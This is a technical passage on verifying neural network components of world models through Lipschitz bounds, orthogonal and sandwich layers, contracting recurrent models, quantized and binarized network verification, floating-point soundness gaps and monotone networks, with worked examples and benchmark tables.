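*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. The usual shortcut is to bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiply the bounds. Multiplying by a matrix W lengthens the difference between two inputs by at most a factor equal to the *spectral norm* of W, which is its largest singular value. A ReLU never lengthens a difference, so the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

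The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far higher than a network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a block could multiply two numbers by diag(2, 0.5), apply ReLU to each, and multiply the results by diag(0.5, 2). This turns x₁ into 0.5·ReLU(2x₁) = ReLU(x₁) and x₂ into 2·ReLU(0.5x₂) = ReLU(x₂). The block is a pair of ReLUs, so its true constant is 1. But both matrices have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. Ten of these blocks in a row still compute the same pair of ReLUs, so the true constant is still 1, but the bound is 4¹⁰, about a million.

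The bound is loose here because one matrix stretches the direction that the next one shrinks. A spectral norm measures how much a matrix stretches, but not in which direction. Trained networks have the same problem. Wang and Manchester trained a small network with a proved Lipschitz bound of 1, and the product of its spectral norms was 65.9. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes a method for computing tighter constants that hold only near a given input. For digit classifiers, the method proved that the label doesn't change within distances on average 6.14 times larger than those from a trivial bound.

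### Spectral normalization

A designer can build a bound into the network instead of measuring the constant after training. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, as Shi and colleagues did for the drone's ground-effect network. The product bound is then 1, and multiplying the output by L gives a network with a bound of L.

In the example, this turns the matrices into diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). Each block now outputs a quarter of what it did before, and ten blocks together output about a millionth of what they did before. The bound of 1 is valid, but the network's output barely responds to its input. Training would find better weights than these, but the method limits only the largest singular value of each matrix and doesn't keep the others from being small. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) therefore say in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*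 that the method can under-use the slope the bound allows.

Programs usually estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that this estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz bound that is too small and makes the proof wrong. They describe a widely cited program whose flaws let it certify 98.42% of test digits against changes of a given size, although attacks of that size succeeded more often than this figure allows. A different iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above.

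Rounding in a network can invalidate a proof even when the certifier computes exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs for which a formally verified certifier gave false guarantees, because the certifier assumes real arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. To fix this, he bounds the rounding error separately. In a world model, one would add that bound to the model error.

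### Orthogonal layers and sorting

An *orthogonal* matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so all its singular values are 1. Networks built from such matrices waste less of the allowed slope, but ReLU still wastes some of it. Consider

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network can compute |x| with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). Both sets of weights have a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Scaling both sets down to a norm of 1 gives |x|/2. Anil and colleagues proved that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activations are monotonic and act on one unit at a time, then a network whose slope has size 1 almost everywhere must be linear, so no arrangement of layers can compute |x| under these constraints.

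They therefore replaced ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, the absolute value works out exactly:

1. Multiply x by (1/√2, −1/√2), which has a norm of 1.
2. Sort the two numbers, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Multiply by (1/√2, −1/√2) again and add, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves lengths just as an orthogonal matrix does. This keeps the product bound close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. The bound multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, so it is loose when the directions of largest stretch don't line up between layers. Layers that stretch every direction by exactly 1 avoid this problem. In a network of square orthogonal matrices and sorting, nearby inputs stay exactly as far apart as they started, so the bound of 1 is exact. The bound becomes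 somewhat loose again where layers change width.

Anil and colleagues trained networks to classify digits with a Lipschitz bound of 10. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was closer to 8, while the sorting network got much nearer the bound. In another test, where a perfect score was 1, networks had to reproduce cone-shaped functions of 512 variables. Seven-layer networks scored 0.49 with ReLU, 0.88 with sorting in pairs and 1.00 with sorting whole layers.

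Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training takes extra computation. One method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which turns a singular value of 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The values approach 1 from below, so the Lipschitz bound still holds if the iteration stops early.

### Parameterizing the bound directly

Wang and Manchester found a way to use ordinary activations with less waste. Their *sandwich layer* computes

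√2·AᵀΨ·σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹B·x + d),

where σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, d is a vector of constants, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. If the layer has only one unit, then A, B and Ψ are plain numbers and the slope of the layer is 2AB times the slope of σ. Since 2AB is never more than A² + B² = 1, the slope can't exceed 1. The same holds for layers of any size.

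The block from the example is a sandwich layer. Setting A and B to the identity matrix divided by √2, and Ψ to diag(0.5, 2), gives its two matrices, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). The construction therefore gives a bound of 1 for the block and for ten blocks in sequence. It constrains the matrices on both sides of the activation together, so the bound accounts for stretching that the next matrix undoes.

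A formula turns any list of numbers into matrices that satisfy the condition on A and B, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network without breaking the bound. Earlier methods enforced an equivalent condition as a constraint during training, which became a bottleneck at around 1,000 units. Wang and Manchester also proved that their formula can produce every network for which the best known polynomial-time method can certify the chosen bound.

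To measure how close their networks came to the proved bound, they divided the steepest slope they could find by that bound. For networks fitted to a square wave with a bound of 10, the result was 94% for sandwich layers, 64.5% for orthogonal layers and 47.9% for *almost-orthogonal* layers, which approximate orthogonal layers with less computation. With a bound of 1, individual orthogonal layers reached at least 99% of their bound, but the whole network reached only 74%, because the layers' steepest directions didn't line up.

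### Recurrent models that forget their starting state

A world model runs for many steps, so a designer may want to limit the growth over a whole run. A model is *contracting* if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other,

|xₜ − yₜ| ≤ K·αᵗ·|x₀ − y₀|,

where α is below 1 and K allows for some initial spreading. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, constructed models for system identification, the task of learning equations of motion from data, that are contracting for every possible setting of their parameters. The class includes all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks.

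Contraction bounds the accumulated model error without a verifier. If each step adds an error of at most e, the total error is at most K·e/(1 − α) however long the run, by the same geometric series as for proved ranges. With K = 2, α = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the model's prediction stays within 1 of the real state, as long as the real system remains in the region where e applies.

Recurrent equilibrium networks are slow to run because each step requires solving an equation in which the units depend on one another. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) avoids this equation by connecting a linear system in a loop with a deep network whose Lipschitz bound is 1. The linear system reduces every signal that passes through it, so disturbances die out. These models trained and ran up to ten times faster than recurrent equilibrium networks, with similar accuracy on system identification and control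 tasks.

A contracting model pulls states together, so it suits only systems in which the effect of the starting state fades. It can't describe two drones that hover at different heights on the same fixed thrust, but it could describe them if a controller steered both to the same height.

### What a limit on the slope costs

For a component with one output, the loss of accuracy comes from the limit on the slope, not from the architecture. Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with suitably constrained weights can approximate any one-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 arbitrarily closely. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves the same for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Such a layer avoids the problem with ReLU because it can compute −|x| as x − 2·ReLU(x). Brau and colleagues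 regard the question as open for several outputs and ordinary distances.

Suppose the real quantity jumps by h at some point, as the force on a drone's leg does at touchdown, and the model has a Lipschitz bound of L and is accurate to within d somewhere on each side of the jump. Between those two places the model's output has to change by at least h − 2d, which takes a distance of at least (h − 2d)/L. So the model errs by more than d across a strip at least that wide. With h = 1 and d = 0.1, the strip is at least 0.8 wide for L = 1 and at least 0.08 wide for L = 10.

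Raising L narrows the strip but doesn't reduce the largest error. Any continuous function misses a jump of height h by at least h/2 right beside it, whatever its slope. A jump of 1 newton therefore adds at least half a newton of model error, which is the drone's entire margin. A written rule for when the leg touches the ground can fix this.

A steep but continuous change is less of a problem. If the real force rises by 1 newton over 0.2 metres, a model with L = 2 can rise by only 0.4 newtons over that distance. The errors at the two ends must make up the remaining 0.6 newtons, so the error is at least 0.3 newtons at one of them. With L = 5, the error can be zero.

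### Measured costs in system identification

*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) compares networks built from sandwich layers with ordinary networks of the same size. Both kinds learned from noisy measurements of a simulated linear system, oscillator and two-link robot arm. For the arm, each network learned only the effect of friction, and written equations supplied the rest, as in a hybrid world model. The table shows averages over four training runs.

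| | Linear system | Oscillator | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated constant of the real function | 2.01 | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| Lipschitz bound, ordinary network | 18.91 | 5.27 | 15.18 |
| Lipschitz bound, constrained network | 2.01 | 4.02 | 2.55 |
| Test error, ordinary network | 0.00541 | 0.00268 | 0.00268 |
| Test error, constrained network | 0.00540 | 0.00267 | 0.00268 |
| Bound on largest error, ordinary network | 2.36 | 1.10 | 4.11 |
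| Bound on largest error, constrained network | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The constraint did not measurably reduce accuracy in these tests. However, the mean squared test errors are so close to each other that they may mostly reflect noise in the data, which would hide a small loss of accuracy. Accuracy did fall when Wei and colleagues set the bound well below the real function's Lipschitz constant. The bound therefore has to be at least about as large as that constant, which the designer has to know or estimate.

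A smaller constant also tightened the bound on the model error. The bound uses the inequality that Alsmeier and colleagues later applied to controllers, and it depends on the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the real system. For the linear system, that sum fell from about 21 to 4. Wei and colleagues estimated the real system's constant from the data and treated the noisy measurements as exact, so these figures are unproven estimates. Even for the constrained network, the bound on the linear system is seven times the typical test error.

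They also bound how far a simulated run can drift from the real one. If the error in the rate of change is at most a, then after time t the distance is at most

(a/L)·(e^(L·t) − 1).

For the ordinary network on the linear system, this bound on the distance is about 20 million after one unit of time. For the constrained network it is 1.6 after one unit and 14 after two, although the whole region is only 6 wide. The system spirals inward, and any two of its runs approach each other at a rate of 0.2. The constant of 2.01 comes almost entirely from the rotation, which the formula treats as growth. With the decay rate in place of the Lipschitz constant, the distance can never exceed 0.51/0.2 = 2.55.

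A designer can get most of this benefit by bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network that predicts the next state, instead of one that predicts the rate of change. A network that predicts the state of this system 0.1 time units ahead needs a Lipschitz constant of only 0.98, so errors shrink from one step to the next.

### Certified image classifiers

Most research on Lipschitz-bounded networks concerns image classifiers. The network gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by M, no change to the image smaller than M/(√2·L) can alter the label. The *certified accuracy* at a given distance is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which M/(√2·L) is at least that distance.

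*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest figures on most standard tests, using orthogonal matrices throughout. The table gives its results for networks with fewer than a billion parameters. A distance of 36/255 could be a change of 36 levels out of 255 in a single colour value, or a change of about two thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image.

| Images | Parameters | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
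|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 labels) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The CIFAR networks were also trained on artificially generated images. Without them, a version with 64 million parameters reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% certified accuracy at the smallest distance. An orthogonal network from 2021, with 21 million parameters, reached 74.6% and 61.4%. On the full ImageNet set, an earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 52.3% and 40.7%, and certified accuracy barely rose for networks with over a billion parameters.

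These numbers measure the accuracy that remains when a network must keep a wide margin around each image. Requiring wider margins lowers ordinary accuracy. One almost-orthogonal network certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at the largest distance but classified only 71.6% correctly, while a LipNeXt network trained on the same images certified 43.3% and classified 85.0% correctly. The tradeoff is different for a world model, because its outputs are quantities that must be close to measured values.

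### Why rescaling doesn't help a physical model

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that classifiers lose no expressive power when their Lipschitz constant is bounded. Dividing the scores of any network with constant L by L gives a network with constant 1, and every image keeps its label because the highest score is still the highest. To illustrate this, they trained a network with a bound of 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it learned 99.96% of them. They attribute the poor accuracy of earlier networks partly to a training loss that was badly matched to small scores.

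The argument is right for classifiers, but it depends on discarding the size of the output. The drone's ground-effect network outputs a force in newtons. If its constant is 10 newtons per metre, dividing the output by 10 gives a network with a constant of 1 that predicts a tenth of the force, so the program that uses it has to multiply by 10 again. Over heights within 0.1 metres of a known point, the rescaled output can vary by 0.1 either way, which is still 1 newton after the multiplication. Expressing the force in kilonewtons also makes the constant smaller, but it shrinks the safety margin by the same factor. Béthune and colleagues concede an "obvious lack of expressiveness for regression tasks".

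Some networks in a safety proof resemble classifiers. For a barrier certificate, only the sign of the output matters, along with the direction in which the output changes where it equals zero. Dividing the certificate by its Lipschitz constant keeps it valid, so any certificate that an ordinary network can represent can be rescaled to meet a bound of 1. Rescaling doesn't make the certificate easier to check, because it shrinks the gap between the output and zero by the same factor as the slope. Checking gets easier only if training widens that gap relative to the slope.

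## Quantized and binarized networks

A *quantized* network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers, typically of 8 bits or fewer. A *binarized* network restricts these values to +1 and −1. Manufacturers quantize networks mainly to save memory and energy, but quantization also has two advantages for verification. A solver can exactly represent a network that uses finitely many values, and integer arithmetic gives the same answer on every machine as long as nothing overflows.

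### One unit in integers

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, divides the sum by a power of two and rounds down, then limits the result to the range from zero to the largest value its bits allow. For example, a 4-bit unit might have weights 7 and −3, a constant of 4 and a divisor of 8. For inputs 12 and 5, the sum is 84 − 15 + 4 = 73. Dividing by 8 gives 9.125, which rounds down to 9. This is within the allowed range of 0 to 15, so the unit outputs 9.

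In binary, dividing by 8 and rounding down drops the last three digits. The whole unit is therefore a circuit of simple operations on bits, which can be written as a formula for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. Bit-vector solvers accept the integer operations directly, and integer-programming solvers accept them as linear constraints on whole numbers. All three encodings include the rounding.

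### A binarized neuron counts agreements

Suppose a binarized neuron has five inputs, each +1 or −1, and weights (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1). It outputs +1 if the weighted sum is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. Each input that has the same sign as its weight adds 1 to the sum, and every other input subtracts 1. If k inputs match the signs of their weights, the sum is k − (5 − k) = 2k − 5, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when k is at least 3.

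Now write xᵢ = 1 for an input of +1 and xᵢ = 0 for −1, and let v be 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it doesn't. Then

a = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) + x₄ + (1 − x₅),

and two linear constraints describe the neuron:

3v ≤ a and 3(1 − v) ≤ 5 − a.

If v = 1, the first constraint requires at least three agreements. If v = 0, the second requires at least three disagreements, so there are at most two agreements.

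For a SAT solver, one can write two clauses for every group of three inputs, one making v true if all three agree and the other making it false if all three disagree. With five inputs, that takes 20 clauses. With 101 inputs and a threshold of 51, it would take about 4 × 10²⁹, so practical encodings add variables that keep a running count.

The integer constraints stay short, but they become loose when the solver lets v be a fraction, as it does before it starts splitting cases. With 101 inputs and 50 agreements, the neuron outputs −1, so v should be 0, but the constraints allow any v up to 50/51. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, attribute the problem's difficulty to this gap. Their method works forward through the network one layer at a time, solving a small integer program to find units that can take only one value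 and fixing them before the main search. Within a limited time, it verified networks against larger input changes than earlier integer-programming methods could.

### Finitely many cases can still be too many

A component with few quantized inputs can be checked by running it on every possible input. If the drone's ground-effect network takes height, speed and thrust as 8-bit numbers, it has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A graphics processor can run a small network on all of them in seconds, which gives the exact output range for any box of inputs. Six 8-bit inputs would have 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 280 trillion, and a camera image has far too many to check this way.

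Beyond that size, verification is as hard in the worst case as for ordinary ReLU networks. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the reduction from 3-SAT still works, because it needs only the numbers 0, 1/2 and 1 and enough bits to count the clauses. Restricting a problem to whole numbers often makes it harder. For example, linear programs have fast algorithms, but linear programs with whole-number variables are NP-complete. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) gives the corresponding result, stated in its title, for a class of networks that operate on graphs.

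Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit, and most researchers believe it contains problems harder than any in NP. They concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify than idealized ones that use exact real arithmetic.

Alsmann and colleagues argue that many people have misread this theorem. Its proof uses numbers 2ᵏ bits wide, where k is the number of "for all" variables in a logical formula. If k is 30, each number has more than a billion bits, but the problem looks small on paper because that width can be written in ten decimal digits. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, even with bit-vector specifications, if the network's weights are already stored at the precision it runs at, as in any real 8-bit network.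 With linear specifications, it is NP-complete even if the precision is a separate input. It is harder only when the precision is a separate input and the specification can refer to individual bits. So the theorem is no reason to avoid quantized components.

### What exact solvers have managed

Solvers for quantized networks have handled much smaller networks than the best ReLU verifiers. A linear relaxation fits a ReLU well because the function has only two linear pieces, but it fits a quantized activation poorly because an N-bit activation is a step function with up to 2ᴺ steps.

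Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit image classifier with 52,650 parameters and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They asked whether the label it gives an image could change if each pixel's value changed by up to a given number of integer steps. The table compares their bit-vector encoding with the best version of an earlier one.

| Largest change per pixel | Digits, earlier encoding | Digits, new encoding | Clothing, earlier encoding | Clothing, new encoding |
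|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

The median time for a solved digit fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Most of the improvement came from interval propagation, which computes a range for each unit before the solver runs and deletes the parts of the activation that the unit can never reach. The solver settled 318 of the digit cases with all the optimizations on, but only 107 without the interval analysis. Two other optimizations, using fewer bits per variable and reusing multiplications, added almost nothing. So even an exact solver depends on reasonably tight bounds that are quick to compute.

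*QVIP* (2022) encodes quantized networks as integer programs. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) notes that classical solvers of this kind slow down severely as networks get deeper and wider. It instead proposes Ising solvers, which search for the lowest-energy state of many coupled two-valued variables.

### Training a quantized network to have tight bounds

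*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) builds the interval analysis into training. Rounding down and cutting off never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to the two ends of a range bounds the result. If each input in the 4-bit example can vary by 1 in either direction, the sum varies by up to 7 + 3 = 10 around 73, so it lies in [63, 83] and the output lies in [7, 10].

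Training adjusts the weights to keep such ranges narrow, but gradient descent fails on the rounding steps, as it did on the piecewise-constant networks. Lechner and colleagues use a standard workaround, rounding when they compute the output and ignoring the rounding when they compute the gradient. They report better certified robustness than earlier quantized networks, but also that low precision makes this kind of training difficult. A later framework, *ARQ* (2024), uses different precisions within one network and aims to keep it accurate and certifiably robust.

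They also built a verifier that always reaches an answer and runs entirely on a graphics processor, unlike earlier solvers for quantized networks. It always finishes because the number of possible inputs is finite, so splitting can eventually cut a box down to a single input. Interval propagation on a single input is the same as running the network.

### Binarized world models for planning

The closest precedent for a quantized neural component is *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces*, in which Buser Say and Scott Sanner trained binarized networks to predict the next state of four small worlds. These were a maze that an agent walks through, a shop that orders stock to meet a repeating cycle of demand, a computer network whose administrator has to reboot machines before they fail, and a video-game room where the player must fetch a key while an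 enemy chases them under rules the planner doesn't know.

For each task they collected 200,000 transitions, kept a tenth for testing, and chose the smallest network with a test error below 3%.

| Task | Input bits | Hidden layers | Output bits | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 3 × 3 | 13 | 36, 36 | 9 | 0% |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | 29 | 128, 128 | 25 | 0% |
| Stock, 2-step cycle | 7 | 96, 96 | 5 | 0.018% |
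| Stock, 4-step cycle | 8 | 128, 128 | 5 | 0.34% |
| 4 computers | 16 | 128, 128 | 12 | 2.97% |
| 5 computers | 20 | 128, 128, 128 | 15 | 0.98% |
| Room with enemy | 12 | 128, 128 | 4 | 0.65% |

As with the ReLU planner described earlier, they copied the network once per time step and asked a solver for the best plan. The SAT-based planner found a plan within an hour for all 27 problems, which ranged from 2 to 12 steps, and proved 25 of the plans optimal. They also tested an integer-programming version, which found plans for 20 problems and proved 19 optimal. This version was much faster on the easy stock problems, averaging about half a second against 55 seconds, but fell behind as the networks grew. The same encoding could be used to prove safety, by having a solver show that no sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state in the learned model.

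The planners then had to produce plans that worked in the simulator. If a plan failed, the algorithm ruled it out and searched again. The SAT-based planner solved 23 of the 27 problems. With four computers and three steps, it ruled out at least six plans and still had no valid one after an hour. A model that is wrong on 3% of transitions would get a random three-step plan right about 91% of the time, if its errors were independent. The planner seems to have chosen disproportionately many transitions that the model got wrong.

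A verifier would also have to allow for these errors, which is hard in a discrete world. Widening the range of a force by 0.1 newtons covers every error up to that size, but no small margin covers the error when a model puts the enemy in the wrong square. The proof would have to allow several possible next states wherever the model might be wrong, which requires finding all of those places. For the 5 × 5 maze, this can be done by checking every position and move.

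### Proofs over real numbers can fail on real hardware

Murray found a gap between a certifier's real-number arithmetic and the network's floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. This gap affects most verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs for which a supposedly exact verifier's proofs of robustness were false on the running network.

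Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 1 rounds to 1000, so 1000 + 1 − 1000 gives 0, while 1000 − 1000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they process at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another. Every verifier they tested missed some of these networks, including verifiers that round their own bounds outward. An honestly trained network is unlikely to fail this badly, but a developer who has reason to distrust a network's source can't rule it out.

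A verifier's bounds hold if the machine always computes in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit. Integer additions give the same result in any order unless they overflow, and engineers can prevent overflow by using enough bits. Summing 64 products of 8-bit numbers needs at most 23 bits, and processors usually provide 32.

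A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to its quantized copy. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found networks that met a specification at one precision but violated it at another. Engineers therefore have to verify the quantized network itself or prove a bound on how much its outputs can differ from the original's.

### Safe control with rounding errors

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, took the second approach for controllers. They extended the method of proving a loose control strategy safe and then checking that the network stays within it. They treat rounding, sensor noise and imperfect motors as disturbances of limited size that an opponent chooses. Sensor errors change what the controller reads before it acts, and rounding and motor errors change its action afterwards.

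Some strategies that are safe in theory fail under any disturbance. Suppose a robot can only drive towards a wall and picks any speed that won't reach the wall within one control cycle. At the wall the only safe speed is zero, and the slightest upward error causes a crash. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can use up the remaining distance one cycle at a time. If the robot can also reverse, it can always choose a speed that is safe even with the worst error added. An example controller with one-second cycles and speeds of up to 10 was proved safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both speed and measured position. A program then generated code using at most 17 bits, which ran in 30 clock cycles, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

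The method also worked on control networks of realistic size. The published strategy for a cruise controller with 256 ReLUs did not tolerate errors, because it relied on braking at exactly full force. After the strategy was revised, the proof with an acceleration error of up to 1.0 took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the idealized version. The proofs for two aircraft-collision networks took 27 and 19 minutes, up from 19 and 16.

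The networks needed surprisingly high precision, up to 32 bits for the cruise controller to stay within an error of 1.0 and 42 bits for the aircraft networks to stay within a tighter limit. These figures probably reflect loose estimates more than actual rounding error, since the program bounds rounding errors with interval or affine arithmetic, and those bounds widen from layer to layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies zonotopes to the same problem. An exact solver could handle a 6-bit network directly, but Teuber and colleagues point out that bit-vector tools don't accept the real-valued polynomial constraints that their physics requires.

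A hybrid world model can partly avoid this conflict. An exact solver can compute the network's output range on each box of inputs and pass only that range to the program that handles the physics. The proof then has no information about how the output varies within each box, so the boxes have to be small.

### Coarse numbers for continuous quantities

If the ground effect ranges from 0 to 1 newton, an 8-bit output can match any force to within 0.002 newtons and a 4-bit output to within 0.03. A single two-valued output can be off by 0.25 newtons, half of the landing's safety margin. Rounding the inputs also adds error. An 8-bit height over a range of two metres is off by up to 4 millimetres, which shifts the prediction by up to 0.02 newtons where the force changes by 5 newtons per metre.

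Rounding does more harm when the network predicts the next state than when it predicts a force. A drone sinking at 0.03 m/s moves 3 millimetres in a 0.1-second time step. If the network can only output heights 8 millimetres apart, the model rounds the drone back to its starting height at every step, so the modelled drone never descends. If the network supplies only the force and hand-written equations update the height and speed, an error of 0.03 newtons changes a 1 kg drone's speed by 0.003 m/s per step.

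Rounding acts like model error in the recursion for the width of the proved range. If rounding a predicted state to the nearest of several values spaced q apart moves each end of the range by at most q/2, it widens the range by at most q at every step. With a growth factor of 0.9, the total width added by rounding levels off at 10q at most.

Engineers don't need to add a separate rounding term if they measure the model error on the quantized network, running exactly as modeled in the verification. If they measure the error of a floating-point network and then prove bounds for an idealized or quantized version, they also have to include the difference between the two in the model error.

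## Monotone networks whose range takes two evaluations

If two tanks have the same inflow, the one that starts fuller is still at least as full as the other a minute later. A tank's next level is a *monotone* function of its present level, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Designers can build this property into a network, so that a verifier needs only two evaluations to find the exact output range over a box of inputs.

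### Two corners of a box

Every point x in a box lies between the lower corner, where all inputs are smallest, and the upper corner, where they are all largest. If f is monotone, then

f(lower corner) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(upper corner).

A monotone network's smallest and largest outputs over a box of inputs occur at two opposite corners, so evaluating it there gives the exact range. If the output falls as some input rises, the designer feeds in the negative of that input. For example, if the drone's ground effect weakens with height and strengthens with thrust, then at a fixed speed the force over a box of states is largest at the lowest height and highest thrust, and smallest at the greatest height and lowest thrust.

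The function max(a, b) is also monotone. For a and b in [0, 1], evaluating it at (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the exact range [0, 1], while the triangle relaxation gave an upper limit of 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* calls it surprising that relaxations fail on such easy functions. But the relaxations don't use monotonicity, and a verifier can use it only after someone has proved that the function is monotone.

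If a monotone network predicts the whole next state, the verifier can cover many time steps by running the model twice, once from the lower corner of the starting box and once from the upper corner. Each step preserves the order, so every run that starts in the box stays between these two. To allow for model error, the verifier subtracts e from the lower run and adds e to the upper one at every step. *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (2024) uses the one-step version of this argument to bound reachable sets for a controller. The argument doesn't apply to the rotating square from the wrapping example, because a turn of 45 degrees computes the new x as 0.71x − 0.71y, which falls as y rises.

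### Non-negative weights

A network is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive and its activations never decrease. The constants added in each layer can have any sign. Raising an input then cannot lower any weighted sum or activation in the first layer, and the same holds for every later layer, including the output. Another approach is to train an ordinary network with a penalty wherever its output falls as an input rises. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that this enforces monotonicity only around the training data, and that certifying it afterwards can take too much computation to be practical.

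Non-negative weights rule out some monotone functions as well as all non-monotone ones. With ReLU activations, such a network can compute only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downward. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x on [0, 1], which every such network misses by at least 1/8 somewhere. Suppose the network is within c of √x everywhere. At x = 1/4, convexity keeps its output at or below 1/4 + c, but the output must also be at least 1/2 − c, so c can't be less than 1/8. This matters for world models because the flow out of a tank depends on the square root of its level. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, proved that these networks can't even approximate max(a, b), which is both monotone and convex.

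Adding a second activation removes the restriction. The mirror image of ReLU, min(z, 0), rises and then goes flat, so it lets a network with positive weights represent functions that bend downward, such as min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0). Sartor and colleagues proved that three hidden layers alternating between the two activations can fit any monotone set of data points exactly.

The restricted network may have to be much larger, though. Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks of on/off threshold units. They constructed a monotone function that a general network of moderate size can approximate, but a network with non-negative weights needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

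### Subtracting one monotone network from another

The tent-shaped function from the hand calculation rises and then falls, so it isn't monotone. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, handle such functions with a network of the form

N(x) = P(x) − Q(x),

where P and Q are both monotone networks. Over a box, N is smallest at worst when P is at its minimum and Q at its maximum, so

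P(lower) − Q(upper) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(upper) − Q(lower).

This takes one evaluation of the pair at each corner. Functions that someone can bound in this way are called *mixed-monotone*.

The width of the bound depends on how the function is split into P and Q. The original formula for the tent-shaped function has P(x) = x and Q(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1), which gives [0 − 2, 2 − 0] = [−2, 2]. The same function is also the difference of P(x) = min(x, 1) and Q(x) = ReLU(x − 1), which gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 1]. If the function is the drone's ground-effect force in newtons, the tighter bound lowers the proved upper limit on the chance of a hard landing from 75% to 25%.

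The bound improves because P(x) = x keeps rising after x = 1, so Q has to rise twice as fast to make the function fall. These two rises cancel in the function but not in the bound.

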